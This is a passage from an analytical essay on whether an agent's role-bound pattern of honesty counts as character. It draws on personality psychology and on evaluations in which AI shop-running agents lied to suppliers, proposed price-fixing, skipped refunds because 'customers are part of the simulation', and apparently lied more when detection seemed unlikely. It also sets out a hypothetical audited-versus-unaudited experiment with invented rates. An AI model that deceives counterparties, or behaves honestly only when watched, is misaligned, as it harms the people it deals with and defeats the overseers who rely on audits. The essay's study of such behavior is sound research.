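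Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, according to Manthorpe, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If this belief triggers the lies, the same models might be honest with real suppliers, and the lies would be less worrying.

But the belief doesn't affect every model the same way. Opus 4.8 also often knew it was in a simulation, and this sometimes made it ask what punishments the designers might have programmed. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run proposed it. Andon Labs thinks remarks about being in a simulation are often rationalizations. If so, a model may mention the simulation mainly when it is already looking for an excuse. Lies would then be more common in passages where the model says nothing is real, even if the belief caused none of them.

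Andon speculates that the low chance of detection explains Fable 5's behavior, but warns against drawing too much from one evaluation. On this reading, what Fable 5 will do depends on how easily someone could catch it, not on how much harm it would do. A supplier can't easily check what a competitor quoted, and a hint about prices can pass as ordinary business talk, whereas insurance fraud leaves a false claim on file. Fable 5's reasoning included the idea that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

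The risk of detection explains more of the other results than one might expect. It fits Opus 4.8, which worried about being reported. It also fits Opus 5.5, because the recipient of a false price history can't check it, while a rival who receives a price-fixing proposal may report it. But Opus 5.5 may instead have learned that price-fixing is a crime and regard an invented quote as ordinary haggling, which would explain its conduct just as well. Fable 5's refusal of insurance fraud has a similar explanation, since the word "fraud" identifies the wrongdoing and "market stabilization" doesn't. This explanation is weaker for Fable 5 than for Opus 5.5, because Fable 5 also knew that price-fixing was illegal.

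It is hard, even in principle, to tell whether a model lied because it believed nobody would find out or because it believed the business was simulated. A model that cares only about consequences will lie when the gain is greater than *pL*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the loss if it is. Believing that nobody will find out lowers *p*. Believing that the business is simulated, and that only the final balance counts, lowers *L*. Either belief can lead to the same lie, so a transcript of the lie isn't enough to tell which was responsible. A model that cared about not deceiving the supplier would not make this calculation, so neither belief should affect it much.

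On current evidence, the negotiating role alone is the weakest of the four explanations for most of these models, though it is still a serious one for Opus 5.5's lies to suppliers. The instruction to maximize money probably matters, because the models mistreat so many different people. The evidence for the other two explanations is mostly the reasons models wrote down while deciding, which can't settle the question. An experiment to settle it would have to change one feature at a time while keeping the model the same.

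### Project Vend, a real shop

In *Project Vend*, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small real-world shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with Andon's help. It, too, had instructions to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers.

It was generous rather than ruthless. Employees talked it into discounts, it gave some items away, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also made false claims, including that it had discussed restocking with an Andon employee who didn't exist and that it would deliver products in person wearing a blazer. But it gained nothing from these claims and seems to have been confused. They probably wouldn't count as lies by the standard Andon later adopted for Vending-Bench.

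In December 2025, Claude agents ran another real shop, a vending kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Project Vend differed from Vending-Bench in too many ways to serve as a control, so comparing them can't show that Claude is gentle with real people and ruthless in simulations. Project Vend used Sonnet 3.7, an older and much weaker model. Its customers worked for the company that had made the model, and it could chat with them every day, while the simulated Charles Paxton deals mostly with strangers by email. Later real shops had similar customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry, where customers could place special orders with the agents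 over Slack.

The older model's weakness matters most, because a model that can be talked into giving away its stock isn't showing much restraint when it doesn't cheat its suppliers. Opus 4.8 raised the same doubt by dealing with fraudulent wholesalers and paying high prices. GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of restraint because it plainly knew how to make money. For Claude, we lack evidence of how a strong model such as Opus 5.5 behaves when buying from real wholesalers. If it told them truthfully what it currently pays, the belief that nobody real gets hurt would become a better explanation of its lies in Vending-Bench. Even then, it might be truthful because real wholesalers can check its claims with their competitors.

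## When an if-then pattern counts as character

Each of the four explanations of the Claude models' lies fits part of what the models did, and anyone could make it fit the rest by adding conditions. The same is true of explanations of people's behavior. If the negotiator lies to one buyer and is honest with the next, a loyal friend can say that she lies to all buyers except those who mention their children. A theory that accepts such patterns is too permissive, because everybody would then have a signature, even someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to lie.

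### Why some pattern always fits

Ordinary bargaining has four features that might trigger the negotiator's lies. The buyer expects her to conceal her limit, he is her opponent, she is acting for a principal, and a false statement would probably benefit her side and go undiscovered. A situation can have or lack each feature, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of situation. An if-then table lists, for each type, whether she misleads people or tells them the truth. With two options for each of 16 types, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables.

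As long as she always acts the same way in situations of the same type, at least one of these tables fits everything she has done. If she doesn't, her friend can add a fifth feature, such as whether she slept badly, and choose from 2³² (more than four billion) tables.

Suppose her records cover only two of the 16 types. She misleads people when all four features are present and tells the truth when none is. The records settle two entries and leave 14 open, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tables still fit. For each of the other 14 types, half of those tables predict a lie and half predict the truth. Without some further assumption, we can't use ten years of such records to predict what she would do in a new type of situation.

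Observers usually also assume that the rule is simple. Only ten of the 65,536 tables are very simple: she always misleads people, she never does, or she does so exactly when one particular feature is present or exactly when it is absent. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to mislead people in ten different types of situation would match one of these ten tables less than 1% of the time, so a match would be worth taking seriously if the observer had chosen the four features in advance. An observer who could pick from a hundred features afterwards would have about 200 simple rules to try, and one of them could fit the coin tosses nearly 20% of the time.

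The philosopher John Doris makes a related complaint in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. The psychologist Gordon Allport had written that even habits inconsistent with a trait don't prove the trait is absent. Doris replies that if a contrary habit can't count against a trait, it is hard to see what could, and that a theory this lenient is unfalsifiable.

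The reply to the permissiveness objection is that a signature must do more than fit past behavior. It must be stable, meaning that the person responds the same way when the same type of situation recurs. It must also predict her behavior in situations other than those used to identify it. The camp study tested only stability, because both sets of occasions for each child contained the same five types of situation.

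The buyer's question about the leaking roof would test the second for the negotiator, since only the shared expectation of concealment is missing there. Writing down a prediction beforehand makes it possible to be proved wrong, unlike the friend's explanations of her exceptions afterwards. A truthful answer would rule out all but one of the four single-feature rules. It would also leave 8,192 tables, but most are so complicated that nobody would propose them except to rescue a failed prediction.

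A related criticism is that CAPS adds nothing to common sense. The philosopher Christian Miller argues in *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?* (2016) that the model redescribes commonsense platitudes in technical language and finds evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a psychologist, John Johnson, who was "somewhat depressed" by the enthusiasm for a model that relabels desires, beliefs and abilities. The criticism has some merit, since one could explain the negotiator's answers to the buyer and to her colleague without mentioning units or activation. But common sense alone never led anyone to calculate profile stability, and an explanation in everyday words must also predict new cases.

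### Narrow traits

Doris accepts that people have stable patterns of behavior but denies that most of these amount to character as Aristotle's followers understand it. On the view he attacks, which he calls globalism, an honest person behaves honestly on repeated occasions of the same kind and also across very different kinds of situation, including those that make honesty difficult. She also tends to have other good traits, such as loyalty and courage. Doris accepts the claim about repeated occasions and rejects the other two. He replaces them with "local" traits, which are stable but tied to narrow kinds of situation.

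Much of Doris's evidence comes from experiments in which a small change in circumstances made a large difference to behavior. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, describes one in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed someone who seemed to need help. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. On Doris's view, most people are compassionate when they aren't in a hurry. Upton calls people who are honest only in front of an authority figure "authority-figure-present-honest".

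On this account the negotiator has one trait for colleagues and another for buyers, and it makes no sense to ask which is her real character. Such local traits are enough for many purposes. *The Possibility of Virtue* (Alzola, 2012) quotes Doris's example of parents who hire a babysitter. They need to be confident about what he will do on Tuesday from seven to eleven, not about whether he is generally admirable. People can also use local traits to manage themselves. Upton retells another of Doris's examples, in which a woman knows she is loyal to her husband only when sober, so she turns down dinner and drinks with an interested colleague.

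Nobody has said how narrow a local trait should be. In *The Fragmentation of Character*, another chapter of his book, Doris divides courage into physical and moral courage, then divides physical courage into courage on the battlefield, in storms and at heights. He adds that a soldier may be brave under rifle fire but not under artillery fire. A review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same difficulty about honesty. A man might be honest at work, or only about financial disclosures or matters that affect his ambitions, and Doris's theory gives no particular reason to expect consistency at any of these levels. Local traits therefore face the permissiveness objection too, because whenever one fails to predict what someone does, a defender can replace it with a narrower one.

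Mark Alfano writes in *A plague on both your houses* that the most disturbing of the experiments, in which trivial features of a situation seemed to control people, have also replicated poorly or not at all. He points to another line of research on eight broad features of situations, such as whether there is a job to be done or a chance to deceive someone. Together, these features accounted for 24% to 74% of the variance in behavior, compared with 3% to 18% for traits. Each of them can give a person a reason to act, even if it is sometimes a bad one, so their influence threatens the idea of character much less than the influence of a smell or a coin found in a phone booth would.

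### Virtue as a special kind of if-then pattern

Two philosophers have used CAPS to defend the virtues against Doris. Nancy Snow, in *Virtue as Social Intelligence*, argues that the experiments tested for consistency across situations that are objectively alike, when they should have compared situations that seem alike to the person. Daniel Russell makes a similar case in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues*. Alfano reviews both books in *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations* and says that Snow and Russell treat virtues as the CAPS traits that are admirable, respond to reasons and involve a special kind of intelligence.

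For Russell, this is the practical intelligence to work out what a virtue requires in a particular case. In his example, someone must decide whether to ask for drastic medical treatment that may save her mother but will probably lead to long suffering. She wants to be compassionate but has to work out what compassion requires here. Similarly, when a buyer asks for the owner's limit, the negotiator may want to be honest but still has to judge whether honesty requires her to answer, allows her to refuse, or even allows her to bluff.

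However, defining situations by how the agent sees them brings back some of the permissiveness. A man who sees every conversation he could profit from as a kind of bargaining can cheat his customers, his partners and his brother and still be consistent in his own view. To say that he has a signature, a researcher would need evidence of how he saw each conversation other than whether he cheated in it.

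Even with such evidence, his consistency wouldn't make him virtuous. Wilson and Miller (2018), in *Virtue Epistemology and Developing Intellectual Virtue*, quote Russell's condition that a consistent trait is a virtue only if the person's own standard of consistency is also ethically good. They also describe Snow's example of someone who is reliably compassionate, but only towards small animals. Her pattern is stable, and each instance of it may be admirable, but it falls short of the virtue because she still has to learn to notice and respond to people's distress.

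Wilson and Miller doubt that many people will become virtuous this way, because it requires an accurate view of one's own failings and a prior wish to be better, and it leaves out how much other people and institutions can help. These doubts are about how people acquire virtue, so they don't affect the standard itself. We can say what is wrong with the pattern of Snow's animal lover even if she never changes.

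Alfano also finds it hard to imagine that CAPS, a model developed with troubled young people, could support a theory of virtue. This overstates the problem, since later researchers found if-then patterns in coaches and in some college students. More seriously, he reports that Russell explicitly calls his own theory of virtue unfalsifiable. A theory of what virtue is may not need to make predictions, but the claim that a particular negotiator has the virtue of honesty does.

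Miller thinks most people's traits are neither virtues nor vices. According to Metapsychology's *Character and Moral Psychology*, a review of his 2014 book, these "mixed" traits have significant good and bad aspects. They are global, unlike Doris's local traits, so the same trait affects behavior in many kinds of situation. Miller would probably say that the negotiator has one trait concerned with honesty, which includes a dislike of betraying people who trust her and a willingness to deceive when a client needs it.

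In principle, one could test which of them is right about her. Suppose a client is ruined because he relied on a careless remark of hers, and she becomes much more sensitive to how people rely on what she says. If a single mixed trait produces both sides of her conduct, she should become more careful with both buyers and colleagues. If she has two unrelated local traits, the change may well be limited to whichever group the client reminds her of.

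Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, thinks that looking for separate traits is a mistake. The situationist experiments looked for independent dispositions to behave in stereotypical ways, cut off from how people reason. In the older tradition, character is a person's whole set of motivations, including her desires, her beliefs about the world, and her ultimate goals and values. These are more or less consistent with one another, and in a virtuous person they support each other. Kamtekar therefore doesn't take inconsistent behavior to show that a person lacks character, but that something in her thinking or motivation has kept her from organizing her motivations.

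On Kamtekar's account, we can't tell whether the negotiator's character is well organized just from how differently she acts in her two roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on this view, a person may look very inconsistent to outsiders even though her behavior makes perfect sense given her own goals and plans. We would have to know how the negotiator reasons about the buyer and about her colleague, and whether she could consider both lines of reasoning together without wanting to give one up.

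### From intelligible to virtuous

CAPS gives no reason to think a person's character is sound just because her pattern is stable and we can see why she behaves that way. The rejection-sensitive men Mischel and Shoda describe are reliably violent in some situations, and their pattern is as intelligible as a kind person's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, CAPS traits could be virtues, vices or something mixed, and they could be broad or narrow, so Doris could accept much of the model and still deny that most people are virtuous.

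Doris also gives an example of someone consistent but immoral. A Nazi who can't be bribed to spare Jews acts consistently on his values, and Doris thinks he very arguably has integrity. Refusing bribes would be reassuring in a customs officer, but it makes the Nazi worse, because a corrupt Nazi would have let some people live.

Much of the disagreement over what counts as character is about whether the word should imply approval. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as a set of stable behavioral dispositions that shape how an agent deals with ethically significant situations. By this definition, an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character, and so does an incorruptible Nazi. By contrast, the model of virtue in *The Emerging Science of Virtue* ties virtues to values that help make up a good life, though it allows them to vary with a person's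 role and situation. A pattern could easily meet MacAskill and Davidson's definition without fitting this model.

### Four tests for a role-bound pattern

These arguments suggest four tests for someone who behaves differently in one role. A pattern that fails the first isn't a disposition. The other three show whether the pattern is part of a coherent character and whether anything justifies the difference.

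**Stability on repetition.** The difference between the roles should recur when the person or agent meets the same types of situation again, and in new examples that nobody used to find it. Doris usefully requires someone with a trait to show it with a probability markedly above chance, though not every time. Like the camp researchers, he counts only behavior that departs from the norm for the situation.

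It matters whether the trigger gives a moral reason for the difference in behavior. A trigger can explain why someone lies in one situation and not another without justifying it. The smell of garbage, for example, is no reason to lie. A low chance of being caught is a kind of reason, since it makes lying less risky, but it doesn't change what the listener loses by believing a false answer. A shared expectation that both sides in a negotiation will hide their limits may change that loss, although philosophers dispute whether buyers have accepted it.

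Snow's method, as Alfano describes it, helps here. A person notices that she is generous in good moods and stingy in bad ones. She asks why she gave when she was cheerful, finds that the reason applies just as well when she is gloomy, and resolves to act on it then too. The negotiator can likewise ask why she tells her colleague the truth. If it is because he will rely on her answer and suffer if it is false, she has less reason to be truthful about her limit to a professional buyer, who discounts such claims, but just as much reason to be truthful to him about the roof.

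**Goals that explain both sides.** The same goals should explain both the honesty and the exception. If they don't, the person may simply have two separate habits, as Doris would expect, and nothing in her own thinking keeps one from spreading to situations where she now follows the other. Behavior alone rarely shows whether the goals are shared. Alzola argues that psychologists can't infer virtues from what people visibly do. A neighbor who gives $300 to an appeal, for example, may be generous or may want people to think he is.

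One way to find out is to change what the supposed goal requires. If the negotiator says she bluffs out of loyalty to the owner, the owner could tell her he would rather accept $20,000 less than have her mislead anyone. Loyalty would then be a reason not to bluff. If she keeps bluffing, she was probably doing it because she likes to win. A researcher could test an AI agent in the same way, by changing the operator's stated wishes while giving the agent the same opportunity to lie.

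**Limits that hold inside the role.** An agent that acts on the reason for its exception will stop making it when that reason no longer applies. For the negotiator, that happens at the question about the roof. An agent that responds only to the label "negotiation" will apply the exception to everything said in the negotiation.

A limit is informative only if the agent gives something up by keeping it. A negotiator who truthfully says a roof is sound shows little about their honesty, because they had no reason to lie. The limit also has to match the reason for the exception, because agents can stop at points that reason doesn't explain. Claude Fable 5 refused insurance fraud but proposed price-fixing, so it did have a limit, though perhaps one based on the risk of detection.

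The limits test requires only that an exception go no further than the reason given for it. Some philosophers would require more. Upton reports Neera Badhwar's view that virtues come in sets within each domain of life, so a person can't be just to her friends without also being kind and honest to them. By that standard, a negotiator whose only scruple was about leaking roofs would not have the virtue of honesty in her work. Doris, by contrast, expects conflicting traits even within a single domain.

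The incorruptible Nazi passes three of the four tests. His conduct is stable, one set of goals explains both his murders and his refusal of bribes, and he keeps his limits even when breaking them would benefit him. He fails only the test about the trigger, because the fact that someone is Jewish is not a moral reason to kill them. Stability, a single set of goals and firm limits are signs of a coherent character, which is worth knowing about anyone we deal with. Whether that character is good depends mostly on what makes the person treat people differently.

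### An experiment with two agents

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents, A and B. Each negotiates with suppliers and also assists the company's own staff. Before each conversation, researchers choose at random whether to tell the agent that an auditor will check its factual claims or that nobody will. The rest of its instructions stay the same. The researchers then count the conversations in which the agent makes a false statement, leaving out honest mistakes. To do this, they could use Andon Labs' rule and count a false statement only if the agent had the true figure in front of it at the time. The numbers below are invented.

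| | Negotiating, audited | Negotiating, unaudited | Assisting, audited | Assisting, unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| Agent B | 5% | 60% | 1% | 25% |

A real company might have data for only two of these columns. Managers often review what an assistant tells the staff, but nobody reads its emails to suppliers. Comparing unaudited negotiation with audited assistance would give rates of 42% and 2% for A, and 60% and 1% for B. Both agents would look like honest assistants who become ruthless when they negotiate, and B would look somewhat more ruthless than A.

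Overall averages would not help either. If all four conditions are equally common, A makes false statements in 21.5% of its conversations and B in 22.75%.

With all four columns, one can separate the effect of the role from the effect of auditing. The average effect of the role is the difference between negotiating and assisting, calculated once with auditing and once without, and then averaged:

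- Agent A: [(40 − 2) + (42 − 2)] / 2 = 39 points
- Agent B: [(5 − 1) + (60 − 25)] / 2 = 19.5 points

The average effect of removing the audit is the difference between unaudited and audited conversations, calculated for each role and then averaged:

- Agent A: [(42 − 40) + (2 − 2)] / 2 = 1 point
- Agent B: [(60 − 5) + (25 − 1)] / 2 = 39.5 points

Nearly all of the variation in A's behavior comes from the role. B responds twice as strongly to auditing as to the role, so the two-column comparison had mixed the two effects. B's rate is 59 points higher in unaudited negotiation than in audited assistance. Moving B to the negotiating role while keeping the audit raises the rate by only 4 points, and then removing the audit raises it by the other 55.

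B's average role effect of 19.5 points is misleading because negotiating adds 4 points to B's deception rate when someone is checking and 35 when nobody is. B seems to be looking for chances to deceive without being caught, and a negotiation offers more or better ones. This pattern is close to Upton's "authority-figure-present-honest" person and is what we would expect from an agent that weighs the gain from a lie against the risk of discovery.

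Two hundred conversations in each of the four conditions would be enough to tell the two agents apart. Each agent's average auditing effect would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so A's true effect could be anywhere from −4 to 6 points and B's from about 35 to 44. Showing that auditing makes no difference at all to A would be much harder, because the researchers would need about 9,500 negotiations of each kind to reliably detect a gap as small as the one between 40% and 42%.

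The agents also have to believe what they are told about auditing. If A assumed that somebody was always watching, the instruction would have had no effect, and its honesty as an unwatched assistant would remain untested. If A assumed that nobody ever checked, its 2% rate as an assistant would be impressive. The researchers could look for signs of either belief by giving A another task where auditing should matter, such as one where it can skip tedious work.

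B fails the test about the trigger because an audit changes the chance of being caught, not what the listener loses by believing a lie. A hasn't passed it yet, because the experiment shows only that something about negotiating makes A lie, and that role combines an opponent, a principal, a profit and a shared expectation of concealment. The researchers would next have to vary those features one at a time, as they varied the audit.

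They would also need to know what A lies about. Suppose nearly all its false statements are about the highest price its company will pay, and it tells suppliers the truth when they ask whether the company can pay its bills. A would then have a limit in roughly the right place. If it lied just as often about the company's solvency, a supplier could ship goods and never be paid. A would then fail the limits test, and the 39-point role effect would indicate an agent that treats the word "negotiation" as permission for anything.

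A company that had to choose today might still prefer B if it could audit every conversation, because B made false statements in only 5% of its audited negotiations, compared with 40% for A. But the company would then be relying on its auditors, and B's record gives it strong reason to expect false statements in any conversation they miss.

### Whether the boundary lasts

An agent can pass all four tests this month and fail them next year. In Beckmann and colleagues' study of Australian professionals, the average link between demanding tasks and conscientiousness weakened over two years. Further training can change a model's pattern much faster. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and the model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The problem did not appear when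 the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. This suggests that bad conduct learned in one task is more likely to stay confined to that task when the context gives a legitimate reason for it, though writing code is very different from bargaining. MacAskill and Davidson expect many users to get round an AI's character by rewriting its instructions or training it further. A company that trains its agent to bargain harder should therefore test it again as an assistant, even if nobody meant to change how it treats the staff.
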